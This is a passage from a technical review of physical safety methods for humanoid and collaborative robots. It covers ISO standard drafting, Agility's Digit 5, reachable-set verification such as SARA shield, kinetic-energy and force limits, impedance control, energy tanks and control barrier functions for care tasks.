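Work on the draft began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, an article from Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group. By June 2026 the draft had reached stage 30.20, at which the committee's members are consulted on the text. Drafts normally go through a wider enquiry and a formal approval before publication. A European project to adopt ISO's text began in January 2026.

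A study group of the engineering association IEEE has also called for ways to measure stability and for standards on how a robot should respond when it falls. In September 2025, Oitzman (2025) reported in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* that the group's leader, Aaron Prather, expected standards to take another 18 to 36 months. That would mean publication between March 2027 and September 2028.

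### A humanoid that sits down

Agility Robotics, an American company that proposed the ISO standard and is helping to write it, learned about the falling problem from its own humanoid, Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes how it added an external safety controller to an early version. The robot fell over if communication with the controller failed, so the safety measure had created a new hazard. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that Agility then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop so that the robot can stop without falling. Even so, Agility kept these robots behind barriers.

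In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot it designed to work near people without barriers. *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the press release, which lists three responses to a person: "avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects.

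Agility calls this "cooperative safety" and describes it as sharing a space at a safe distance. Digit 5 therefore still depends on separation, and it has to detect a person early enough to finish sitting down before they arrive. It does so at least once in the video. The company has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence about working without barriers. The article also describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

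Agility is working with the safety company FORT Robotics to supplement the robot's own sensors with sensors elsewhere in the building and a portable stop control for supervisors, according to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026). The building's sensors could detect a person behind a corner before the robot can, which would give the robot more time to sit down. Agility plans to ship Digit 5 in 2027, possibly before ISO has published the standard.

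## Proving each movement safe before it is made

An installer usually calculates a separation distance or a speed limit once, for the worst situation the robot could meet. If sensors track the person, the control software can instead repeat the calculation just before each movement. It predicts every place the arm and the person could reach before the arm has stopped. The arm cannot hit the person if these regions do not overlap, and otherwise it must move slowly enough for contact to be harmless. This gives a mathematical proof that one short movement is safe, provided the proof's assumptions are true.

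### Everything that could happen next

The reachable set of a robot or a person contains every state they could be in at a given time. In slightly simplified form, Thumm and colleagues define it as

R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) ∈ X₀, and u(τ) ∈ U, w(τ) ∈ W for all τ from 0 to t }

Here x(t) is the state at time t, and X₀ is the set of possible starting states, given sensor errors. U contains the possible commands and W the possible disturbances. An arm following a planned trajectory has little freedom, so its reachable set is a narrow tube around the plan. A person's commands come from their muscles and are unknown to the software, so U has to include everything the muscles could do, and the reachable set grows quickly.

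In general, no computer can calculate this set exactly. The equations of motion for an arm with several joints have no general formula as a solution, and the set contains the results of infinitely many combinations of starting states and disturbances. Software therefore calculates an over-approximation, a simpler shape that is certain to contain the exact set. If the arm's shape doesn't touch the person's, the arm will miss the person, but the shapes may touch even when no collision is possible.

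### Why grids stop at a few dimensions

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a more ambitious method. It determines, for every possible state, whether the robot could avoid a collision whatever the person does. Each state s receives a value,

V(s) = max (robot) min (person) min (time) m(s(t))

where m is the safety margin, for example the distance between arm and person. V(s) is the smallest margin that will occur if the robot always makes its best move and the person always makes the worst one. The states with a positive value form the largest possible safe set, and the same calculation yields the best evasive action in each of them.

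Computers find V by solving a differential equation on a grid, which limits the method to about five or six variables. A three-joint arm already has six variables, and a grid with 100 values for each needs 8 terabytes of memory at 8 bytes per point. Sun and colleagues also consider exact calculations of this kind impractical for humanoids.

A check during operation avoids the grid because it covers only one planned movement, from one measured state, over a fraction of a second. It can also use shapes that are better suited to many variables. Pereira and Althoff's *Safety Control of Robots under Computed Torque Control Using Reachable Sets* presents an early scheme for robot arms that uses zonotopes, shapes defined by a centre and a list of directions in which the set extends. According to Liu and Althoff's *Online Verification of Impact-Force-Limiting Control for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*,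 the computation for a typical zonotope algorithm grows with the cube of the number of variables. Doubling the variables from seven to fourteen therefore multiplies the computation by eight, whereas it squares the number of points in a grid.

*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) describes a 2020 planner that calculates reachable sets for each joint in advance and combines them during operation into a set for the whole arm. The stored sets are valid only while the arm's behavior matches the model used to calculate them, and *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* identifies rapidly changing contact as a weak point.

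### Capsules around limbs and links

The check has to finish within one control step, so the shapes must be easy to compare. A capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, is one of the simplest. It contains every point within a fixed radius of a line segment. Two capsules overlap if the shortest distance between their segments is no more than the sum of their radii. Checking this takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

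In the open-source tool SaRA, Schepp, Thumm and colleagues, in *SaRA*, divide the body into 14 parts and enclose each in a capsule or a ball. A ball around the hand grows with time:

r(t) = r₀ + δ + v_max · t

The hand's radius, r₀, is 20.5 centimetres (enough for a long hand pointing in any direction), the measurement error δ is 4 millimetres, and the hand's top speed v_max is 2 metres per second. In the team's experiments, the arm took 0.187 seconds to brake on average, plus a delay of 0.01 seconds. In that time, the ball grows to a radius of 60 centimetres. With the longest braking time, 0.528 seconds, it grows to almost 1.3 metres.

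The tool makes two further predictions. One assumes that a hand accelerates by at most 50 metres per second every second. For a hand at rest, this gives a smaller ball than the speed limit does during the first 80 milliseconds and a larger one afterwards. The other prediction uses the fact that a hand cannot be further from the shoulder than the length of the person's arm. The person must be inside all three predicted regions, so the robot arm is safe in any time interval in which at least one region does not touch it.

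Calculating all three predictions and comparing them with the arm took less than 100 microseconds, while robot controllers typically allow 500 to 4,000 microseconds per step. Schepp and colleagues then had a person walk up to the arm, punch at it, aim a headbutt at it and move a box beside it, and the arm stopped before contact every time.

### SARA shield step by step

Stopping before every contact rules out a handover. An earlier version of the software had a mode that allowed contact, but according to *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) it first slowed the arm to 5 millimetres per second. SARA shield, which Thumm and colleagues developed at the Technical University of Munich, lets the arm touch a person at any speed that keeps its kinetic energy below an injury limit. It goes through the following steps:

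1. The software turns the requested action into an intended trajectory for the next control step. It adds a fail-safe trajectory that brakes the arm to a standstill along the same path.
2. For each short interval until standstill, it compares the space each robot link could occupy with the space each body part could occupy. Pairs that do not overlap need no further check.
3. If contact is possible, it checks whether the link could trap the body part against an object or another link. If it cannot rule this out, it treats the contact as clamping.
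4. It compares the arm's kinetic energy with the limit for that body part, type of contact and shape of link.
5. If the whole plan passes, the arm makes the intended movement. If any interval fails, the arm follows the fail-safe trajectory from the last plan that passed.

The team's test arm, a six-joint Schunk, repeated this cycle every 6 milliseconds. The checks took 0.41 milliseconds on average.

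The software can rule out clamping if the person is too far from the table to reach it in time, if the gap between the link and the table is wider than the body part, or if the link is moving away from the table. For the last test, it calculates a lower bound on the speed at which every point on the link is moving away, because when a link turns, its nearest point can retreat while its far end swings towards the table. If body parts could be stacked, such as both hands under the gripper, the software adds their thicknesses and applies the stricter of their limits.

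Suppose the gripper carries a bracket with a sharp corner across the assembly bench. While the bracket is well above the table, a hand it strikes can recoil, and the kinetic energy limit for a corner is 0.375 joules. Once the gap is narrower than the thickness of the hand, the hand can no longer recoil, and the limit falls to 0.02 joules. In one of the tests, the Schunk arm had a reflected mass of 4.26 kilograms. With that mass, the arm can move at up to 0.42 metres per second while the bracket is well above the table, but only 0.10 metres per second once the gap is too narrow for a hand.

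The energy in step 4 is

T_i = ½ q̇_iᵀ · M(q) · q̇_i

where M(q) is the inertia matrix from the reflected-mass formula, and q̇_i contains the joint speeds, with every joint beyond link i set to zero because those joints do not move link i. Like any limit on total energy, this check works without knowing the direction of the contact.

This step has a small gap because the software compares the energy with the limit only at the start and end of each interval, and the energy could peak in between. An arm that sped up for 3 milliseconds and then braked for 3, both at 5 metres per second squared, would move 0.015 metres per second faster in the middle than at the start or end. For an arm that started at 0.10 metres per second, this would add about 30 per cent to the energy. A plan is unlikely to contain such a peak, but a complete proof would have to bound it.

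### Why safety carries over to the next step

Each check covers only the time until the arm has stopped, usually less than a second. A series of these checks can still protect a person for a whole shift, by mathematical induction.

The arm starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. If the arm begins a control step with a verified plan, consisting of one intended movement followed by a stop, it makes that movement while the software looks for a new verified plan that begins where the movement ends. If the software finds one, the arm begins the next step with a verified plan again. If not, the arm carries out the stop it already has. Either way, the arm is safe during the next step, and the same reasoning applies to the step after that.

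The previously verified stop remains valid even if the person has since moved, because the check covered everything the person could do until the arm was at rest. For the same reason, the arm in Pereira and Althoff's scheme can safely fall back on its last verified path if a new calculation does not finish in time.

Braking along the planned path keeps the calculation simple, but the arm never swerves to avoid someone. The argument also relies on a stationary arm being safe, which is false when a person's hand is already under the gripper.

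### Where the person is and how fast they move

Thumm and colleagues assume that the sensors locate the person with a bounded error and delay. Their experiments used a motion-tracking system, which is easier to trust than an ordinary camera. The proof still holds with a larger error if the bound allows for it, but allowing for an error of 5 centimetres would make every capsule 5 centimetres thicker, so the arm would slow down earlier. The proof fails if the system loses track of a hand behind the arm or misidentifies it as part of the bench, since no realistic bound covers such an error. Liu and Althoff show how to avoid relying on tracking. When their software has no tracking data, it treats contact as possible at any moment and keeps the arm slow throughout.

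The second premise is that no body part approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second, but Beckert and colleagues found that people can exceed this speed. In Liu and Althoff's collision tests, the hand moved at about 1.7 to 1.9 metres per second. A hand moving that fast could reach the robot arm before the arm has slowed to a permitted speed.

Measured limits would be a better basis than a conventional figure. In *Overapproximative Arm Occupancy Prediction for Human-Robot Co-existence Built from Archetypal Movements*, Pereira and Althoff had 38 people punch and swing their arms as fast as they could. They used the extreme joint positions, speeds and accelerations to predict the space an arm could occupy. The predicted space contained all the movements from everyday activities, sport and dance in a public collection of recordings. The volunteers were aged 18 to 49, with a median age of 24,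 so they were probably faster than most workers. But the model covers only the arm and ignores movements of the shoulder itself.

The software also assumes, as the speed limits do, that people do not actively move into a harmful contact. It allows for a person's speed when it predicts where a contact could happen, but not when it calculates how hard the contact would be. If a worker's face hits the stationary arm at 1.6 metres per second, taking the arm's mass as 4.26 kilograms and the head's as 4.4 kilograms, the tissue has to absorb about 2.8 joules, 25 times the limit for the face. The assumption is reasonable as a rule about responsibility but weaker as a prediction, because a worker who turns round or reaches for a falling screw can hit the arm without intending to.

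### What the arm and its surroundings are like

The proof also assumes that the arm follows its plan within a known error. Engineers can estimate this error by fitting a model to measurements. *Modeling and Identification for Formally Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Liu, 2024) develops this method in detail. The model contains uncertain terms, which an optimisation program makes just large enough for the predicted range to contain every measurement. If the range contains everything the real arm can do, the model is "reachset conformant", and the arm cannot reach any state that the model cannot reach.

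The choice of model affects how wide a range is needed to cover the measurements. A range that is too wide is safe but makes the arm stop unnecessarily. For the first joint of a six-joint arm, a simple model needed a very wide range. When Liu included the delay of one time step in sending commands and receiving readings, the range shrank to about a thirteenth of that width.

However, as Liu points out, measurements showing that the model covered what the arm did during the tests do not prove that it covers everything the arm will do. A heavier workpiece or a worn joint could take the arm outside the range the model covers. Liu suggests checking the model continuously during operation, so that the robot can react when a measurement does not fit it.

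To tell a trapped hand from a free one, SARA shield needs a map of everything that could trap a hand. Engineers usually know where the tables and walls are in a factory, but the map is fixed, so it will not include a heavy toolbox that a worker later puts on the bench. The software could then treat a hand between the gripper and the toolbox as free to recoil, and allow a sharp corner almost 19 times as much energy as it should. Another weak point is that the software uses body dimensions that 95 per cent of people do not exceed. Thumm and colleagues assume that someone informs the system about a particularly large user.

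### What counts as harmless

Pagliarani and colleagues stress that such a guarantee depends on its models of contact and injury. SARA shield takes its limits for blunt contact from the ISO standard, including the 0.11-joule limit for the face that conflicts with ISO's own force limit. Its limits for sharp shapes come from the experiments that used pig claws as a substitute for human hands. The software applies the same clamping limits for sharp shapes to the arms, chest and face, where nobody has tested them.

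The limits for free contact also use two different measures of harm. A blunt surface may hit a free hand with at most 0.49 joules, a limit based on the onset of pain, but a metal ridge may hit it with up to 2 joules, a limit based on skin damage. A blow from the ridge could therefore hurt considerably and still count as safe.

The energy check covers only the first impact, so a separate reaction has to release a trapped hand. Thumm and colleagues triggered this reaction with a force sensor at the end of the robot's arm. This sensor is well placed to detect a hand trapped under the gripper, but it would not detect the robot's elbow joint pressing on someone's shoulder.

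### How much work the arm gets done

Thumm and colleagues also tested SARA shield in the simulation that showed how much a fixed speed limit slows an arm. The simulation used recordings of six people who each did five tasks for three minutes, making 30 trials. In each trial, the simulated arm moved back and forth between two points on their work table. The figures below are for a blunt gripper.

| Method | Path completed |
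|---|---|
| Stop while anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Track the person and stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s while anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| Speed limit from reflected mass, after Haddadin and colleagues | 83.4% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

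The team chose tasks that keep people close to the robot, so the fixed stop zone was bound to do badly. The methods' results would differ much less if a worker visited the bench only once an hour. The people recorded were working beside a stationary robot and could not react to the simulated one. However, a trial with a real moving arm gave similar results, with 93.7 per cent for SARA shield and 55.9 per cent for the method that stops at the last safe moment.

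Distinguishing free from trapped contacts seems to account for the last ten percentage points. This makes sense for sharp tools, because the limits for the two types of contact differ greatly. It is puzzling for a blunt gripper, because the published limits are the same for both types, so the distinction should have made no difference. The simulation may have used limits other than the published ones.

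### What the collision tests show

For trapped contact, the team drove the arm into a certified measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They tested four shapes against five body parts, five times each. None of the 100 measured forces exceeded its limit. This is good evidence that the arm was as slow as the software intended and that the motors did not add a dangerous push. But the researchers entered the position of the body part by hand, so the tests did not involve tracking a person.

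The tests also cannot confirm the limits themselves. No standard sets force limits for sharp shapes, so the team used ISO's stiffness value for each body part to convert its energy limits into forces. For a corner on a hand, this gives about 55 newtons. A measured force below that value shows that the energy was low enough, but not whether the skin would have been cut.

In the free-contact tests, the arm hit a pendulum 145 times. The pendulum weighed between 1.1 and 6.1 kilograms, and Thumm and colleagues set energy limits from 0.1 to 0.7 joules. A tracking system measured how high the pendulum swung, which gives the energy it received, and this was always below the limit. They conclude that the arm's energy was also below the limit, because by conservation of energy it could not have exceeded the pendulum's.

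Conservation of energy implies the reverse. The pendulum cannot have received more energy than the arm had, but the arm may have had much more than it passed on. If two bodies bounce apart perfectly, the share that passes from the arm to the pendulum is

4 · m_R · m_P / (m_R + m_P)²

where m_R is the arm's reflected mass and m_P the pendulum's mass. With equal masses the pendulum receives everything, and the lightest pendulum in the test would have received about two thirds. If the bodies do not bounce at all, the share is only a quarter as large. An arm with 2 joules could then hit a pendulum of equal mass and leave it with 0.5.

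The team noticed that at higher speeds the pendulum's energy was far below the limit, and suspected that the collisions were not perfectly elastic. If so, the pendulum's swing is an especially poor measure of the robot arm's energy. The test does show that a free object about as heavy as a human arm received little energy. To test the claim about the robot, the researchers would have to calculate its energy from its joint speeds at impact.

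### Predicting the force itself

Liu and Althoff check the force of a possible collision directly. Their software also plans a stop after each movement and looks for possible contacts. It then calculates every force that could occur if the arm hit a hand at any moment before standstill, and it approves the movement only if the first peak stays below 220 newtons and the sustained force below 140. The calculation for a free hand allows for the hand moving at up to 2 metres per second, so it does not need to assume that the person contributes nothing to the impact. It does assume that the person does not push back afterwards.

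The force depends on the mass, stiffness and damping of the hand, which nobody knows exactly. The researchers therefore fitted a model to 43 collisions with a free hand and 41 with a hand resting on a table. They chose the values that gave the narrowest predicted range of forces while still covering every measured curve:

f(t) ∈ F(t) for every collision and every time t

Here f(t) is the measured force and F(t) is the predicted range. Because the model is so simple, it needed an error band from 79 newtons below its central prediction to 85 above to cover all the free collisions. The upper margin alone takes up more than a third of the 220-newton limit, even before the arm moves.

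All the clamping tests used the first author's own hand, for safety reasons. The model was fitted to the 41 collisions, so they do not test it independently. Even 41 new collisions without an exception would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 7 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level). Liu and Althoff acknowledge that covering the whole body would require repeating the experiments for every body part and on more varied people. The results also apply only to the controller used in the tests. An energy limit needs no such experiments for each new robot, but it relies on general limits that may not suit a particular person.

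In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) extend the fitting method to movements that make and break contact. This is harder because the equations switch abruptly when the robot touches a surface, and a small error in the moment of contact affects everything that follows. Their model therefore includes uncertainty about the switch and about the motion before and after it. They tested it on two three-joint robots, which hit a rigid surface at 0.1 to 0.25 metres per second. A rigid surface is much more predictable than a hand, so the work is closer to verifying an assembly task than to protecting a person.

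### Newer methods

Several methods from 2026 improve parts of this approach. *LARC* describes one for arms moving among stationary obstacles. The software first encloses the entire planned trajectory in one shape. If that shape is too loose to rule out a collision, the software splits the trajectory only where necessary and checks again. It rejects the trajectory if it still cannot rule out a collision for some piece at the finest division. The check covers every instant of the movement, including those between the recorded positions.

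*A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026) also deals with stationary surroundings. It divides the workspace into cells and labels those that contain obstacles, so a new room requires only new labels. In one test, a robot pressed a lift button with little room for its forearm and elbow, so the software had to check the path of the whole arm, not just the hand. Neither method predicts a person's movements.

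Close work remains difficult. *X-Safe* (2026) notes that combining simplified robot models with reachable sets makes a robot so cautious that it struggles to grasp objects in cluttered spaces. The capsules that model the arm contain a lot of empty space, so they overlap an obstacle while the arm is still a few centimetres from it.

Counting less of the arm's energy is another way to gain speed. Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026), in *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, limit only the part that is directed at an expected contact:

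K = ½ · m_d · v_d²

Here m_d is the reflected mass in the direction of the person, and v_d is the speed in that direction, which counts as zero when the arm is moving away. During a handover, the arm can then retreat or move sideways quickly, though it still approaches the hand slowly. In experiments, the arm's peak speed was about four times as high as under a limit on its total energy.

This works only if the software can predict where the contact will come from. The limit does not protect a second person standing to one side, and an arm moving four times as fast with the same effective mass carries sixteen times the energy. Thumm and colleagues therefore count the energy in all directions, which makes the arm slower.

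## Limiting force when touch is the task

A robot that washes someone's back has to touch them for several minutes. Feeding, massage, rehabilitation exercises and hand-guiding, in which a worker moves the arm by pulling on it, also require contact. Impact speed limits still apply while the arm approaches the skin, but once it makes contact, the main danger is that the motors keep pushing. Engineers therefore have to specify what contact is allowed, and the controller has to keep the force within limits for as long as the contact lasts.

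### What a specification of touch contains

When a robot is meant to touch a person, its force needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. A sponge that barely touches the skin does not clean it, and an arm that supports a patient's leg too weakly will drop the leg. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* adds limits on how fast the force may change and on impulse (force multiplied by the time it acts). These limits can differ between body regions and phases of the task. The direction of the force also matters, because a force along the skin wipes it, while an equal force into the skin compresses it.

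The table sketches what this could mean for three care tasks.

| | Washing a forearm | Feeding with a spoon | Bending a stiff elbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted contact | Forearm, but not the wound dressing | Lips and tongue, but not the throat | Padded cuffs on the upper arm and wrist |
| Force | Enough to clean without hurting | As little as possible | A turning force that the therapist sets |
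| Duration | A few minutes, never long on one spot | Until the person has taken the food | A set number of repetitions |
| Direction | Mostly along the skin | Straight in and out of the mouth | Only around the elbow's own axis |
| If the person wants to stop | Lift the sponge off | Withdraw the spoon once the teeth are clear | Ease the tension but keep supporting the arm |

The permitted areas depend on consent as well as anatomy. Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriTouch*, asked 98 people aged 32 to 77 where a robot could touch them, using a body map with 37 regions. Many of the participants had limited mobility or other disabilities. For practical help, they mostly accepted touch on the arms, hands and back, and they rarely chose the buttocks or genitals. The team turned the answers into force limits:

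f_max = 0.7 · f_pain · S

Here f_pain is a pain limit for the body part, taken from earlier research. S is how often participants chose that part, divided by how often they chose the most popular part. If the pain limit is 100 newtons and participants chose the part half as often as the most popular one, the robot may press with 35 newtons.

The formula is a cautious starting point, but it combines how hard a robot may press with whether it may touch a given part of the body at all. A lower force limit for the abdomen does not meet the wishes of someone who does not want to be touched there. Permission is better expressed as a separate yes-or-no condition that each person sets for themselves and can change at any time.

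A person also needs a way to object during the task. In Madan and colleagues' system, they can say something like "my stomach hurts a bit". The software then lowers the force limit for the abdomen, and the arm retracts to a preset posture before it continues. In a separate trial with 11 people, 10 preferred describing their discomfort to stating a change in newtons. People cannot speak easily with a spoon in their mouth, and some patients cannot speak at all. They need another signal, such as a switch or a turn of the head, and the robot has to distinguish a deliberate push from accidental contact.

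### How little the standards say about long contact

ISO's force limits do not depend on how long a contact lasts once it passes half a second, so the same limit applies to a one-second squeeze and a twenty-minute massage. The pain experiments behind these limits do not show what happens when a lower pressure lasts for minutes or is applied to the same spot hundreds of times.

How long a force lasts can matter a great deal. Bedridden patients can develop pressure sores from their own weight, even if the pressure does not hurt at first. *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding with a Soft Head* (2025) measures both the peak force and the total force over time, because a weak force can become uncomfortable if it continues.

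Zanella and colleagues describe ISO's rules for power and force limiting as guidance for the time before a collision. The rules do not cover how a robot should control a force it applies on purpose. Developers of care robots who use ISO's numbers are also borrowing them from industry.

### Making the arm yield

Impedance control makes an arm respond to contact as if a spring and a damper connected it to a moving target. In one direction, the controller pushes with the force

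F = K · (x_d − x) + D · (v_d − v)

where x and v are the gripper's position and speed, x_d and v_d are the position and speed of the target, K is the stiffness of the spring and D is the strength of the damper.

Suppose the robot should press a sponge against a patient's back with 10 newtons. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the software sets the sponge's target position 5 centimetres beyond the point where the back stops it. If the patient breathes in and the back moves 1 centimetre towards the robot, the force rises to 12 newtons. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the target position is 5 millimetres beyond that point, and the same breath raises the force to 30 newtons.

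The softer setting is gentler but less accurate. Friction of 5 newtons would drag the sponge 2.5 centimetres off its path, compared with 2.5 millimetres for the stiffer setting. In *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions*, Dickson, Pacheco Garcia and colleagues (2025) note that this conflict also affects robots made of soft material, because feedback that makes them follow a path more closely also makes them stiffer.

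The damper limits the sponge's speed when contact ends suddenly. If the patient leans forward, the spring pushes the sponge after them. With a damper of 40 newton-seconds per metre, the 10 newtons in the spring can accelerate the sponge to at most 0.25 metres per second. For hand-guiding, the controller can set the stiffness to zero and keep only the damper, so the arm stays wherever the worker leaves it. Pulling it at 0.25 metres per second then takes about 10 newtons.

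Impedance control does not by itself limit the force. If a planning error puts the target 50 centimetres inside the patient, even the soft spring pushes with up to 100 newtons. The software can prevent this by keeping the target within 10 centimetres of the gripper, which limits the spring's force to 20 newtons. The arm's momentum can still add to that force.

### Giving the controller an energy budget

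A robot is passive if it cannot give out more energy than it had at the start plus whatever others have put into it. In symbols,

E(t) ≤ E(0) + W(t)

where E is the energy stored in the robot and its controller, and W is the work that people and objects have done on it. A spring and damper with a fixed target are passive. They stop being passive if the software stiffens the spring while it is stretched. At a stretch of 5 centimetres, raising the stiffness from 200 to 2,000 newtons per metre increases the stored energy from 0.25 to 2.5 joules, although nobody has pushed the arm. A controller that repeatedly does this at the wrong moments can make the arm vibrate harder and harder.

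Zanella and colleagues explain that a passive robot remains stable in contact with any passive object, even if the designer has no model of the object. This makes passivity useful in care work, where nobody has an exact model of the patient. The guarantee is weaker for a patient who moves, because muscles add energy.

Some useful actions, such as stiffening the arm for a difficult stroke, are not passive. A controller can allow them within a budget by using an energy tank, a number in the software that starts at a chosen value and falls whenever an action adds energy to the robot. When the tank is empty, the controller switches off the actions that draw on it. Some versions refill the tank with energy that the controller's damping removes from the motion.

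The right tank size is hard to choose. Suppose the robot washes a patient's chest with 20 strokes of 30 centimetres each, against friction of 5 newtons. Each stroke takes 1.5 joules, so the whole wash takes 30 joules. A tank filled with 1.6 joules, ISO's energy limit for the chest, would run out during the second stroke. Filling it with 30 joules would let the robot finish, but a software fault could release all of that energy at once, accelerating a robot with a reflected mass of 3 kilograms to about 4.5 metres per second.

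The robot would be passive throughout because it would never exceed its energy budget. Zanella and colleagues therefore call it a misconception to equate passivity with safety. They add that a large tank doesn't affect the controller until it is nearly empty, so it may do little more than satisfy the mathematical proof.

Limiting power, the rate at which energy flows, reduces this danger. A washing stroke that lasts 3 seconds needs half a watt. A limit of 2 watts would allow normal washing but let the robot release at most 0.2 joules in a tenth of a second. Engineers can enforce such a limit with a stronger damper or with a software "valve" that restricts the flow from the tank. One recent design limits both energy and power, but according to Zanella and colleagues it can enforce an exact upper limit on only one of them at a time.

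Even together, the two limits do not cap the force of a steady push. Power is force times speed, so an arm that presses on a trapped hand with 200 newtons without moving delivers no power and uses no energy from the tank. Pagliarani and colleagues note that guarantees for yielding controllers usually cover stability, passivity or energy, not injury limits. They recommend using such controllers as the basis and adding explicit force limits where necessary.

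### Correcting a command before it exceeds the limit

A safety filter sits between the task software and the motors. It lets a harmless command through unchanged and corrects a harmful one as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which measures how much safety margin remains. The margin is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter accepts a command only if

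dh/dt ≥ −a · h

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and a is a positive number that the designer chooses. When the margin is large, the condition allows it to shrink quickly. As the margin gets smaller, it has to shrink more slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If the robot always meets the condition, a margin that starts out positive never becomes negative.

Suppose a robot may press on a patient's arm with at most 20 newtons. The tissue has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the sponge has pressed it in by 10 millimetres, and a is 5 per second. The current force is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 newtons, which leaves a margin of

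h = 20 − 10 = 10 N

If the sponge moves further inwards at speed v, the force rises by 1,000 · v newtons per second and the margin shrinks at the same rate. The condition becomes

−1,000 · v ≥ −5 × 10, so v ≤ 0.05 m/s

If the task software asks for 0.08 metres per second inwards and 0.20 along the arm, the filter reduces the inward speed to 0.05 and leaves the wiping motion alone. In general, it solves a small optimisation problem:

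minimise |u − u_task|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −a · h

where u_task is the command from the task software and u is the corrected command. If the task software keeps asking for more pressure, the margin in the example falls from 10 newtons to 3.7 after 0.2 seconds and to less than 0.1 after one second, but it never reaches zero. A larger a would let the sponge approach the limit faster.

The same condition can enforce a distance, an angle or a speed. For a robot that cuts food, Wu and colleagues use it to keep the arm at least 10 centimetres from people. Engineers set such safety rules in advance. A language model proposes preferences, such as not blocking someone's view of the television, and the filter may relax these. Tasks that involve touch need a maximum force instead of a minimum distance. *Contact-Aware Safety in Soft Robots Using High-Order Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2025)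 describes both kinds of barrier and warns that forbidding all contact can make a robot too cautious to work with people.

### When the contact model is wrong

Many robots have no force sensor at the point of contact, so their software infers the force from how far the tool has pressed in. The filter in the example would then treat a depth of 20 millimetres as the 20-newton limit. If the tissue is twice as stiff as the software assumes, because the patient has tensed a muscle or the sponge has moved over a bone, that depth produces 40 newtons. The filter still calculates a margin of zero, so it has met its condition throughout even though the real force is twice the limit.

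Measuring the force makes the filter less sensitive to an error in the assumed stiffness. When the sensor reads 20 newtons, at a depth of 10 millimetres, the filter stops the robot from pressing harder. The wrong stiffness still makes the margin shrink twice as fast as the designer intended during the approach, but the force stays within the limit as long as the controller updates often enough.

A filter based only on measured force also fails to slow the robot before contact. While the sponge is in the air, the force is zero at every speed, so the filter allows any speed. At first contact the limit drops to 0.1 metres per second, and a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second cannot slow down at once. A margin based on depth avoids this because it also counts the distance to the skin. With the sponge 10 millimetres above the skin, it allows 0.15 metres per second. Applying both limits and using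 the stricter one covers both the approach and the contact.

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* describes a more general form of this problem. A single barrier function often stops being valid when a tool touches a surface, sticks to it or starts to slide, so the robot may need a different one for each type of contact.

### When no command is acceptable

The guarantee requires that an acceptable command always exists. Under the definition Zanella and colleagues use, h is a control barrier function only if, in every state the definition covers, the robot can execute at least one command that meets the condition. In a state with no such command, the optimisation problem has no solution, and engineers call the filter infeasible.

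If the arm's motors are too weak, the contact force can keep rising whatever the filter does. Suppose the force has reached 20 newtons and the patient sits up towards the arm at 0.3 metres per second, while the arm can back away at only 0.1 metres per second. The arm then compresses the tissue at 0.2 metres per second, and the force rises from 20 to 40 newtons in a tenth of a second.

Slow motors can also cause the arm to exceed the force limit when the patient is still. In the example with 10 newtons of margin, the filter permits an inward speed of 0.05 metres per second but then requires the arm to decelerate at 0.25 metres per second squared. An arm that can decelerate at only 0.1 metres per second squared travels another 12.5 millimetres before stopping, which raises the force to 22.5 newtons. The filter therefore has to account for the arm's speed and braking ability as well as the force.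 "High-order" barrier functions address part of this problem by including the speed.

Limits can also conflict. If a patient's leg needs 30 newtons of support but the skin at the contact point may bear only 20, no command satisfies both. The robot would need a second point of support or a wider cradle. An arm that reaches across a patient's body may touch the chest with its elbow and the shoulder with its gripper, so that lifting off one presses harder on the other.

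Madan and colleagues handle such conflicts by ranking the limits. The controller satisfies the highest-ranked limit first, then uses any remaining freedom of movement for the others. This keeps the robot working, but it may exceed a lower-ranked limit, so the controller aims for their comfort thresholds without guaranteeing them. An injury limit should not be ranked this way. If the robot cannot meet it, the robot needs a fallback checked in advance.

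Pagliarani and colleagues add that a filter can intervene abruptly if it acts only at the limit while the task software keeps proposing unsafe movements. They recommend building safety into the task software from the start, so that the filter rarely has to act. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that carry out long sequences of actions, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found only weak formal support for tasks that involve a lot of contact. Washing a patient is such a task, because each change of position creates new contacts.

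### A force limit tested on a soft robot

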